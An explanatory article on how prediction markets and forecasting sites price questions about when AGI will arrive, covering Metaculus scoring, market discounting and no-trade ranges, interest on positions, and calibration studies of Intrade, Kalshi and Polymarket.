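# Prediction markets as evidence about when AGI will arrive, and the objection that distant questions are priced badly

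## What the AGI questions ask and how forecasters are rewarded

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. People disagree about exactly what would qualify and when it will arrive, and those who want a date often turn to websites that collect forecasts from the public. On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Manifold works the same way but uses play money. Metaculus is a forecasting platform where users submit probabilities and receive scores without staking anything.

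Journalists and researchers cite these sites' figures as evidence about when AGI will arrive. Critics reply that such sites handle distant questions badly. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on the site, because the four sites reward forecasters differently and use "AGI" to refer to quite different events.

### From a price to a probability

A yes/no contract on a real-money market typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose "Yes" costs 12 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 20% expects the contract to return 20 cents on average, a profit of 8 cents, and purchases by such traders push the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 5% would rather buy "No" at 88 cents, which they value at 95 cents. The price settles when no trader with money available thinks it is wrong enough to be worth trading on, which is the argument for reading a price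 of 12 cents as a 12% chance.

Market prices give only rough probabilities, even for events close at hand. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on the AI company's first sale of shares to the public, offered "Yes" on one price band at 68.3 cents and "No" at 37.3 cents. Buying "No" at 37.3 cents is the same bet as selling "Yes" at 62.7 cents, so the gap between the buying and selling prices for "Yes" was 5.6 cents. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, rounded to 66%. On a contract priced near 12 cents, a gap that wide would be almost half the price.

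Manifold works the same way but uses a play currency called mana. Traders who are right gain mana and a better standing on the site.

### Scores in place of stakes

*Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus' account of its own method, distinguishes the site from Polymarket and Kalshi because its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. On a question about a date, each user spreads probability over the possible dates. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. A rich or very confident trader can move a market price further than a poor or timid one, but confidence gives a Metaculus forecaster no extra influence.

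Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that every score is based on the logarithm of the probability the user gave to what actually happened. This makes the rule "proper", meaning that users maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, if a user thinks an event is 80% likely, entering 80% earns 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it does not, for an expected score of 28. Entering 90% earns 85 or loses 232, which lowers the expected score to 21. For date questions, the score depends on the probability density the user assigned to the true date.

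Metaculus scores forecasts in two ways. The Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. These scores replaced "Metaculus points", the site's main score until late 2023. Forecasters can win cash only through tournaments, where a user's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores.

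Metaculus averages each score over the whole scheduled life of a question and scores any time remaining after an early settlement as zero, which matters a great deal for AGI questions. The zeros are needed because a question such as "will someone land on the Moon before 2030?" can settle early only as Yes. Without them, a user could profit by forecasting near 100% at the start and lowering the forecast later.

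Metaculus opened one of its AGI questions on 18 January 2020 and will close it on 1 January 2200. If the event happened in September 2027, just over 4% of that 180-year span would have passed, so a user who had held the best possible Baseline score, 183, from the first day would receive about 8 points. One who joined a year before the event would receive about 1. Although the rule gives users no reason to lie, it gives them little reason to put effort into such questions, so something else must draw them. Metaculus lists leaderboards, medals and prizes among the motives, but gives most weight to the wish to be right, to learn, to contribute to a public resource and to have fun.

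### The events behind the numbers

The most cited forecast comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which stood at 15 April 2030 in early December 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, reproduces the criteria. A single system must be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges, exchanging text, images and audio with it, try hard to unmask it as a machine;
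- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions when equipped with suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad test of academic and professional knowledge compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

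The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on a test question or report on its progress while building the car, so a combination of separate specialised programs would fail. The question can settle through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. Even here, a company's statement may be enough, provided it covers these particular abilities.

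In mid-2026, the median date on Metaculus was 8 November 2030, but the middle half of the probability was spread widely, from March 2028 to October 2036.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a second Metaculus question by the user Anthony (2020), sets a lower bar. It leaves out robotics. The system must pass an easier Turing test and a reading test built on ambiguous pronouns, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and be able to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. In mid-2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

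Manifold's *AGI When?* depends only on the Turing test and settles on the year in which an AI exists that can pass a high-quality, adversarial version. About 1,100 people had traded in it by May 2026, when its headline read "2,046 expected".

That headline is easy to misread because it is a mean. Manifold multiplies each year by its probability and adds up the results. When the headline was 2031, one trader noticed that the years 2025 to 2029 held 62% of the probability, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. Small probabilities on late dates had made the mean later. The mean can also be too early, because the last option, 2049, stands for 2049 or any later year. The mean therefore cannot pass 2049, however many traders expect a longer wait.

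Taken at face value, a mean of 2046 with a ceiling of 2049 implies at most about a one-in-five chance that an AI passes the test by 2033. Yet the Metaculus general AI question has a median of 2030, even though it requires a similar Turing test and three other achievements. In March 2026 Manifold displayed 2036 for the same market, so the mean moved ten years later in roughly two months, while the Metaculus median was moving earlier. Some traders doubt that anyone will stage a proper test, or train an AI to deceive well enough to pass one. Those doubts could explain a late date, but they hardly explain the sudden jump, which may well have come from a few large trades.

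The real-money contracts depend instead on what one company announces. Polymarket's contract pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that OpenAI has created AGI. Its price was 12% on 3 June 2026, according to *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), an entry on ClearMarket, a site that compiles the rules and prices of such contracts. ClearMarket graded the rules C for clarity, partly because they refer to both OpenAI and a consensus of credible reporting without specifying which prevails if the two conflict.

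Kalshi's contracts, which have a range of deadlines, also depend on an announcement by OpenAI. Around April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a cryptocurrency app's listing of these contracts, showed 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

Kalshi's market depends on whether OpenAI announces AGI, not on whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI could declare AGI by its own generous definition, with no robot and no Turing test, and "Yes" would pay. Another company could build a system that passes every test on the Metaculus list, and "No" would pay if OpenAI made no announcement. Kalshi's 44% before 2030 looks close to the Metaculus median of April 2030, but this is mostly a coincidence because the two questions are about different events.

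| Question | What settles it | Reward | Latest figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | One system able to pass four tests, including robotics | Score | 15 April 2030 (December 2026) | Median |
| Metaculus, weak AGI | One system able to pass four easier tests, no robotics | Score | 3 September 2027 (mid-2026) | Median |
| Manifold, "AGI When?" | A high-quality Turing test | Play money | 2046 (May 2026) | Mean, capped at 2049 |
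| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | Real money | 12% (June 2026) | Price |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI by a stated date | Real money | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (April 2026) | Price |

### How much money is involved

Very little money has been traded on the Polymarket contract. ClearMarket put its total volume at $78,330 by 3 June 2026. Volume counts a contract again each time it is resold, so it is a poor guide to open interest, the value of the contracts that people still hold. A single trader with a few thousand dollars could probably have shifted the price.

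The previous market, on an announcement during 2025, drew somewhat more trading. Struct, a site that tracks trades on Polymarket, recorded about $358,000 of volume from 1,000 traders, with an average of around $68 per transaction. When "Yes" had fallen to a tenth of a cent, one holder sold 1,750 contracts for $1.75.

AI questions do attract bettors when they will be settled soon. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in late 2025 that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million, well over a hundred times the volume of the 2026 AGI contract. The same article gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026, based on Kalshi and Polymarket prices. It also said Manifold's traders saw even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036. If that year came from an "expected" headline like the one on "AGI When?", the article mistook a mean for a median.

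### The forecasts as evidence

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, offers a careful example of how people use these numbers. Benjamin Todd's *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025) compared five groups: leaders of AI companies, published AI researchers, Metaculus forecasters, and two sets of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on political and economic questions. It gave the Metaculus forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. An updated version, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, has 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, as of February 2026. The review doesn't include real-money prices, and the Metaculus forecast it uses comes from the one platform where forecasters have no stake.

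Todd treats that figure with caution. The definition is too strict about robotics, which lags behind, so an AI might do remote office work long before it can build a model car. It is also too lax, because it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific insight, and a system could satisfy it while being unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus users also seem to be unusually interested in AI, and the skill they have shown on near-term political and economic events may not carry over to a distant and radically new one.

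The superforecaster figures suggest that the choice of people matters. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group more deeply engaged with AI, put the chance at roughly 28% by 2030. Both used the Metaculus definition, so the wording of the question explains none of the gap, but the timing explains some of it because ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts. Todd gives some weight to every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility that expert opinion can neither confirm nor rule out. That conclusion could still hold if the Metaculus median were off by a fair amount, unlike a headline that presents the median as a prediction.

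### The objection

Todd's worry about near-term skill is one piece of a broader, four-part objection to forecasts with a long horizon. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and when the question is officially settled.

Weak incentives could affect forecasts on every platform. On Metaculus, an excellent AGI forecast earns a few points, years from now. Manifold rewards forecasters in mana, its play currency. Polymarket and Kalshi pay in dollars, but researching a hard question costs the same whether the market is large or small, and traders in a market with $78,000 of volume cannot earn back much of that cost.

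Illiquidity, a shortage of money and trading partners, affects only markets. It could leave prices on Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold out of date or let a single trader control them; Manifold's copy of the general AI question had only 23 traders. Metaculus users don't need a counterparty to make a forecast. The closest problem there is that users leave old forecasts in place without updating them.

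Discounting matters when a trade ties up something of value. A dollar in 2030 is worth less than a dollar today, so a trader may decline a bet with good odds unless the platform pays interest on the position. This affects Kalshi's later contracts most. It barely affects Polymarket's contract, which has only a few weeks left to run. Manifold's traders tie up only mana they could have used elsewhere, and Metaculus users tie up no money.

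Calibration is unproven for all four. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and Metaculus's published record shows roughly this for its community prediction. But the site has existed for only about a decade, so the record cannot include results for forecasts made twenty years ahead. The general AI question will add only one outcome to the record when it settles.

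## Why distant prices can differ from what traders believe: theory and experiment

Discounting is the easiest part of the objection to quantify. The discount factor, D, is the value today of a dollar guaranteed to be paid at settlement. For a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar due in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴ dollars today, so D is about 0.855.

### The prices that nobody corrects

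Let D be the present value of a dollar paid at settlement. A trader who gives an event a probability of p and plans to hold a contract until it settles values "Yes" at p × D and buys it only below that price. The same trader values "No" at (1 − p) × D. Because "No" costs a dollar minus the price of "Yes", the trader buys it only when "Yes" trades above 1 − (1 − p) × D. Between those two prices, the trader buys neither. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, proved that this no-trade range appears whenever traders discount the future and widens as they discount more heavily.

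At 4% a year over four years, the range of prices at which a trader will buy neither side is 14.5 cents wide, whatever the trader believes. A trader who believes 5% will not buy "Yes" above about 4 cents, or "No" until "Yes" costs more than about 19. If everyone in the market believed 5%, a price of 15 cents could stand for years. The range is about 81 to 96 cents for a belief of 95%, and 43 to 57 for a belief of 50%. Only the 50% belief is in the middle of its range, and for the other two the price can err much further toward 50% than away from it.

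The effect is stronger at very low prices. When "Yes" costs 12 cents, even someone certain that the event will not happen has no reason to bet against it. Buying "No" for 88 cents and receiving a dollar four years later earns about 3.2% a year, which is less than the 4% that savings earn.

The range also depends on what else the trader could do with the money. If the alternative is a share portfolio returning 10% a year, D falls to 0.683, and a trader who believes the probability is 5% has no reason to trade at any price from 3 to 35 cents.

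### Why the error leans towards 50%

Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, attributes the bias to the different sums the two sides must put up. At a price of 20 cents, a buyer of "Yes" commits 20 cents and a buyer of "No" commits 80. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives an example of how this affects returns. If "Yes" costs 18 cents and is worth 20, buying it returns 11.1%. If "Yes" costs 20 cents and is worth 18, then "No" costs 80 and is worth 82, so buying "No" returns 2.5%. Someone who could earn 4% elsewhere over the same period would make the first trade but not the second, although the price is off by two cents in both cases.

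Traders therefore correct the prices of underpriced long shots but not of overpriced ones, so low prices settle too high. At high prices, "No" is the cheaper side, so prices settle too low. This shift towards 50% depends partly on the spread of opinion, but it appears whenever beliefs cluster symmetrically around a single value.

AGI contracts often come as a series with successive deadlines. Suppose traders agree on the beliefs in the table below and discount at 4% a year.

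| AGI within | Shared belief | Prices nobody corrects | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 9.6 to 13.5 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 2 years | 25% | 23.1 to 30.7 cents | 26.9 cents |
| 4 years | 50% | 42.7 to 57.3 cents | 50.0 cents |
| 8 years | 80% | 58.5 to 85.4 cents | 71.9 cents |

If prices settle near the midpoints, early dates look slightly too likely and late dates look much too unlikely. The error is larger for late dates because the wait is longer. The median stays at four years, so it is the most reliable number to take from such a series. It is still not very reliable, because a price of 43 cents on the four-year contract could persist and would move the implied median to about five years.

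The prices in the table are calculated as if both sides get their money at the deadline. But "Yes" pays as soon as the event happens, while "No" cannot pay until the deadline. If "Yes" buyers of the eight-year contract expected any payout to come after about four years, the bottom of the range would rise from 58 to 68 cents. The possibility of early payment raises every price in the series slightly and makes AGI look a little closer than traders think it is.

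### An experiment with simulated traders

Maresca tested the theory with 400 simulated markets, each containing ten traders run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Every trader began with $10,000 and a private sample of 200 random draws, enough to estimate the event's true probability to within a percentage point or two. The traders did not know that this probability was always either 5% or 95%, values at which the theory predicts large distortions.

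After ten rounds of trading, the traders split their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one. In half the markets, the event settled after two years, over which the safe asset paid 8% and the risky one returned 20% on average. In the other half, it settled after four days, over which both returned almost nothing. Half the markets at each horizon also paid interest on contracts at the safe asset's rate.

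| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Total trading | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |

The longer horizon reduced accuracy by 0.72 percentage points. Antweiler's model, which Maresca extended to fit the experiment, predicted a loss of about 6 points, with an event of 5% probability trading at 11.5 cents. Paying interest removed about 83% of the actual loss. The traders also reported their own estimates. They could see that the price was off but didn't correct it, and the gap between their average belief and the price grew from 1.6 to 2.3 points at the longer horizon.

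The accuracy result depends on using the price of the last trade. When Maresca used the midpoint between the buying and selling prices instead, the loss shrank to 0.40 points and could have been due to chance. So interest removed most of an effect that was small and may be even smaller than it first appeared. The collapse in participation and its recovery are much too large to be due to chance.

The loss in the simulation was much smaller than the model's, probably because nothing pushed the price far from what the traders believed. All ten had good information and similar beliefs. Traders who believe the chance is 5% on a two-year question will leave any price from 4.6 to 12.2 cents uncorrected, so a price that starts near 5 cents can stay there unless something pushes it towards 12. A public AGI market also attracts enthusiasts, people betting for fun and people with their own ideas of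 what AGI means. If they push the price to 12 cents, nobody has much reason to push it back.

For that reason, 0.72 points looks more like a best case than an estimate for a real market. Language models also tend to price assets more rationally than people do. Maresca dropped cautious traders after they hardly entered the market in pilot runs. Trading stopped after ten rounds, so traders could not react to later news or sell early. Two years is also short compared with how long some AGI questions may take to resolve.

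*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, an essay by a developer at the play-money site PlayMoney, discusses a Manifold market that once showed a 30% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. The essay attributes that price to locked-up capital. Buying "No" at 70 cents would have returned 43% by 2030, but a skilled trader could hope to earn that much mana (Manifold's play currency) far sooner in markets that settled within weeks.

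### Interest and loans

As a remedy, Antweiler proposed that the market's operator invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio. Kalshi and Polymarket took the simpler approach of paying interest on traders' positions, at rates they can change.

Kalshi began paying 4.05% interest in October 2024, and in *Great deal. Bad graphic design* it extended the scheme to positions "in any markets". It later set the rate at 3.50% for US users with an average balance of at least $250. The terms exclude no markets, so AGI contracts should qualify.

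For a trader who could otherwise earn 4%, Kalshi's 3.50% interest shrinks the no-trade range on a four-year contract from 14.5 cents to about 2. For one who would otherwise hold shares returning 10%, the range shrinks only from about 32 cents to 22. These figures are approximate because Kalshi pays interest on a position's current value, so a trader who buys at 50 cents earns interest on only 25 cents if the price falls to 25. Gebele and Matthes found in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) that contracts on near-certain outcomes do trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, though the sites differ in other ways that could explain this.

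Polymarket introduced a 4% "holding reward" in September 2025, but only for selected markets. In March 2026 Polymarket listed 13 eligible events, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine. Struct's April 2026 listing, *Earn 4% Markets*, includes a market on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that the official list lacks, so the official list may be incomplete. The OpenAI contract appears in neither list, so it seems not to qualify.

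The omission matters little for a contract so close to its deadline. Even in May 2026, with over seven months left, discounting at 4% could explain an error of little more than 2 cents. Struct's trade log, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, shows one trader paying about $1,860 for "No" at 88 cents, which would return 13.6% if OpenAI makes no such announcement. Most of the other trades were for less than $60. At this horizon, a shortage of traders is more likely to cause errors than discounting.

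Manifold has used loans instead, lending traders back part of the mana they have staked. Traders repay the loan when they sell or when the market settles. A loan earns nothing by itself, but it lets the trader use the same mana elsewhere. If Manifold lent back half of a stake, the cost of waiting would fall by roughly half. But a trader can lose the borrowed mana on a second bet and still owe it on the first.

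### What winnings are worth after AGI

Interest compensates traders for waiting, but it doesn't solve a problem more particular to AGI, which is that the event that triggers the payout may also change the value of money.

Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance and expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them afterwards, perhaps because everything will be cheap. They buy "Yes" at 33 cents. If AGI arrives, they gain 67 cents, which is then worth only about 33 cents to them. If it does not, they lose 33 cents at full value. The trader therefore breaks even at a price of about 33 cents, despite believing the chance is 50%. In general, the odds implied by the break-even price equal the trader's own odds multiplied by the relative value of money after AGI. If a dollar kept only a tenth of its value, the same trader would break even at about 9 cents.

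Traders may also fail to collect because the platform has collapsed or they are dead. If a trader expects this to happen in a fifth of the cases where AGI arrives, and expects money to keep its value in the rest, the price falls from 50% to 44%. The effect is modest because money in a bank would be equally useless in those cases, so the trader gives up nothing there by betting.

The price of "Yes" can also be higher than the probability traders believe. Someone who expects AI to take their job may value money more after AGI, so they may buy "Yes" as insurance. If money were worth twice as much to them after AGI, they would pay up to 67 cents for a $1 "Yes" contract even if they believed the probability was 50%.

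This problem matters little for the contracts that people trade for money, because OpenAI could announce AGI without changing the price of groceries the next day. The problem grows with the scale of the event, and it would be severe for a market on human extinction or a sudden economic explosion.

### Interest rates as a forecast

The same reasoning applies to the bond market, which is far larger. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that because interest rates were low, investors must not be expecting transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. "EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

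People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, and less reason again if they expect to be dead. When people save less, there is less money to lend and interest rates rise. Beneficial and catastrophic AI should therefore both push up real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation. Chow and colleagues express this with a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including their chance of dying), g is economic growth, and σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong,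 in which case anyone who knew better could profit.

The jump to 31% assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. Under uncertainty, the formula gives less weight to futures in which people are rich, because an extra dollar matters less to them there. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% at once and stay there for ten years, and otherwise expect 2%. The ten-year rate would be about 4%, only one point higher than with no chance of such a jump. A 50% chance would give about 9%. Low rates are therefore good evidence against a widespread, confident belief in imminent transformative AI, but poor evidence against a belief that it has a one-in-ten chance, since an ageing population or a change in saving habits could easily offset a one-point rise.

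Critics of the argument also doubt that a better-informed investor could profit. A bet on rising rates pays off only if rates rise while money is still useful, so other people must change their minds in time. An asset that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives would give its last owner nothing of value, so nobody should buy it on any earlier day except in the hope of reselling it to someone more gullible. The investor could instead save less and spend more, but even the very rich cannot spend enough to shift the world's supply of savings, and it would take tens of millions of people to do so. On this view, the real interest rate reflects the beliefs of ordinary savers more than the judgement of the best-informed traders.

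The reply is convincing about bonds but does not cover every bet on AI. Early investors in the chipmaker Nvidia made a great deal of money because others came to share their view while money was still useful. Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to timelines, partly because shares can reflect only the good outcomes, but those profits show that an investor can make money by betting on AI.

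A Kalshi trader can do the same on a small scale. Someone who buys "before 2030" at 44 cents can sell at 70 cents if opinion shifts in 2028, without waiting for AGI or worrying about what dollars will buy afterwards. But the trader is then betting on other traders' opinions and needs to find a buyer in a thin market. A chain of one-year markets, each settling at the next one's price, would not remove the difficulty, because a trader earns nothing by correcting this year's price if next year's is likely to be wrong in the same direction.

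### Points that arrive late

Metaculus users don't lock up money, so the no-trade range does not apply to them. Someone who believes the probability is 5% can enter 5%. Delay alone also gives them no reason to misreport. If delay halves the value of every possible score, the honest forecast still has the highest expected score.

That guarantee fails if the value of the points depends on the answer. On a question about when AGI will arrive, users receive their points sooner if it arrives early. A user who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 4 years or in 20, and who discounts points at 4% a year as if they were dollars, would do best by putting about 65% on the earlier date. A user who expected points to mean nothing after AGI would instead favor a later arrival on a yes/no question, just as a trader would. It seems unlikely that many people treat Metaculus points this way, so any resulting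 bias is probably small.

Lack of effort is a more plausible problem, because an AGI forecast can earn so few points. A 20% chance that the question never settles, or settles when nobody cares, would cut the expected reward by another fifth. A user could reasonably enter a guess and spend no more time on it.

Metaculus' defenders can answer that reputation rewards forecasters sooner. The PlayMoney essay proposes a system much like Metaculus', in which users build a record on short-term questions and that record gives their long-range forecasts more weight. Careful forecasters then gain influence now, without tying up capital. This relies on skill at short-term questions carrying over to long-term ones, which Todd doubted in the case of AGI.

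A site could also score long-range forecasts before the question settles, for instance by comparing today's forecast with the community's view a year later. Users would get quick feedback, but they would earn points for predicting how the crowd's view would change, even if it became less accurate. Short-term questions about parts of the AGI definition avoid this problem because they are scored against what actually happens. A forecaster who carefully studies whether an AI system will assemble the model Ferrari by the end of next year will know within about a year whether that effort led to a good forecast.

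## How well prices have matched outcomes at different horizons

If discounting pulls prices towards 50%, then in markets that have already settled, contracts that traded at 20 cents should have paid out less than 20% of the time, and contracts that traded at 80 cents more than 80% of the time. The gap between price and payout rate should be wider for trades made long before settlement.

### Intrade

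Page and Clemen looked for this pattern in about 513,000 trades from 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 on Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. A presidential election could produce tens of thousands of trades and an obscure question only a few dozen, so they grouped markets whose outcomes depended on one another and drew ten trades at random from each of the 597 groups.

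Pooling all horizons, Page and Clemen found that contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time, while for political contracts the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. They found that prices more than 100 days before settlement were further from the outcomes than later prices, but they showed this only as curves and didn't state the size of the error. Maresca cites them for an error of 4.7 to 10.9 points beyond 100 days, which looks like a misreading. The 4.7 is the gap at 20 cents across all horizons, and 10.9% is how often political contracts at that price paid out.

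Their fitted trend cannot be extended far either. Maresca extended it to two years and got errors of more than 30 points for an event with a 5% chance, which is hard to believe. The longest Intrade market in the data ran for 649 days, and the average was 205.

The amount of trading had no detectable effect on the bias, although Page and Clemen had already excluded the markets with the least trading. The price in a thinly traded AGI market may therefore be erratic without being more biased towards 50% than the price in a busy one.

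They also tested whether traders could have profited from the error. Buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every contract below it earned an average of 9.55% in the later half of the data. That profit would vanish if traders discounted future money at 25% a year, far above the interest on a savings account. Intrade's traders may have had much more profitable uses for their money, such as a series of weekly bets. If not, discounting explains only part of the bias.

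### Kalshi and Polymarket

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, had far more data: 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le measured accuracy with a calibration slope, b, which relates prices to outcomes through the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

Prices are too close to 50% if the slope is above 1, too extreme if it is below 1, and neither if it is exactly 1. The intercept, a, measures any general tilt towards "Yes" or "No".

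On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 for trades in the last hour before a contract closed to 1.32 for trades more than a month before closing. That average covers six subject areas, and the slope differs a good deal among them.

| Calibration slope | 6–12 hours before | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, politics | 1.55 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Kalshi, sports | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
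| Kalshi, cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Kalshi, finance | 0.97 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Kalshi, weather | 0.87 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Kalshi, entertainment | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Polymarket, politics | 1.22 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| Polymarket, sports | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.07 |

Discounting cannot be the main reason Kalshi's political prices were too close to 50%. They were much too close even in a market's last 12 hours, when nobody loses meaningful interest by holding a position. More than a month out, they were also worse than Polymarket's, even though Kalshi paid interest for more of the period and on more markets. Le suggests that political markets attract people with strong opposing convictions, whose trades keep prices near the middle.

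Le found that political and sports slopes also rose with horizon among 2,859 Kalshi contracts that traded at every stage, from over a month before closing to the last day. The political slope was 1.34 on the last day and 1.63 beyond a month, and the sports slope was 0.89 and 1.37. The rise is therefore not just an effect of the mix of contracts changing with horizon, which happens because some contracts, such as hourly cryptocurrency markets, have no trades from a month earlier. The individual slopes are much less certain than 353 million trades would suggest, because thousands of trades can depend on one election. Once Le allowed for this, about half of the variation between slopes could have been noise.

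Prices can also be inaccurate at short horizons. Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied bets on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*. Six hours before the day's peak, contracts priced at 75 to 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

### What the slopes would do to AGI prices

One can correct a price by raising its odds to the power of the slope, if the intercept is ignored. Kalshi's 15% for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 means odds of 0.176 to 1. Raising these to the power of 1.32, Kalshi's average slope, gives 0.101 to 1, or about 9%. The table applies the same calculation to all three Kalshi prices from April 2026, using Polymarket's long-range political slope (1.08), Kalshi's average slope (1.32) and Kalshi's political slope (1.73).

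| Kalshi price | Slope 1.08 | Slope 1.32 | Slope 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% before 2027 | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| 26% before 2028 | 24% | 20% | 14% |
| 44% before 2030 | 44% | 42% | 40% |

The correction barely changes the 2030 figure but could lower the 2027 figure by two points or by ten. The corrected numbers are only guesses, because Le's six subject areas do not include AI or technology. One of the six, entertainment, has a long-range slope slightly below 1, which would raise the prices. Le's "over a month" group also has no upper limit, so it mixes trades made five weeks ahead with trades made years ahead.

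Leaving out the intercept may matter more than the choice of slope. In Kalshi's cryptocurrency markets, the intercept's average size was 0.41, enough to move a price of 44% by about 10 points in either direction, and no one knows what the intercept would be for AGI markets.

### Separating discounting from doubt

A contract that eventually pays a dollar may trade at 96 cents beforehand because traders doubt the outcome or because they dislike waiting for their money. Gebele and Matthes tried to separate these two effects by using contracts whose outcomes hardly anyone doubted.

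In Polymarket's "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" market, "No" cost about 96 cents for months, which implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming if the price is read as a probability. But buying "No" at 96 cents earned only about 4.2% over most of a year, roughly the return on savings, so even traders who were certain of "No" might not have paid more.

Gebele and Matthes collected Polymarket markets in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week. For each length of time to settlement, they took the highest prices, reasoning that these came from the contracts with the least doubt about the outcome, and calculated the annual return a buyer would have earned. The average return was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9%, depending on how strictly they defined "highest". They then divided every price by the discount factor for its time to settlement to see how much of the horizon effect remained.

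Before the adjustment, contracts priced at 90 cents or more were underpriced by a further 1.7 points for each extra 100 days to settlement. The adjustment cut that by 48% to 88%, to between 0.9 and 0.2 points. It worked at least as well when the discount was estimated from one set of events and applied to another.

The lower end of that range is safer. The 88% comes from the loosest definition of "highest", which is the most likely to include contracts that traders doubted, and the method counts that doubt as discounting. Gebele and Matthes also excluded markets in which a near-certain price later collapsed. The remaining favourites almost always won, so their earlier prices look too low even where some caution was reasonable. The result is also weak evidence about a contract at 44 cents, because it comes from contracts above 90 cents.

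### Bias and difficulty

Distant forecasts can be less accurate without being biased. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), reflects both problems. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Gebele and Matthes calculated the score, and the part of it due to miscalibration, for about 507,000 daily prices.

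| Time to settlement | Brier score | After adjusting for discounting | Squared miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 30–60 days | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| 60–120 days | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| 120–180 days | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.006 |
| Over 180 days | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.005 |

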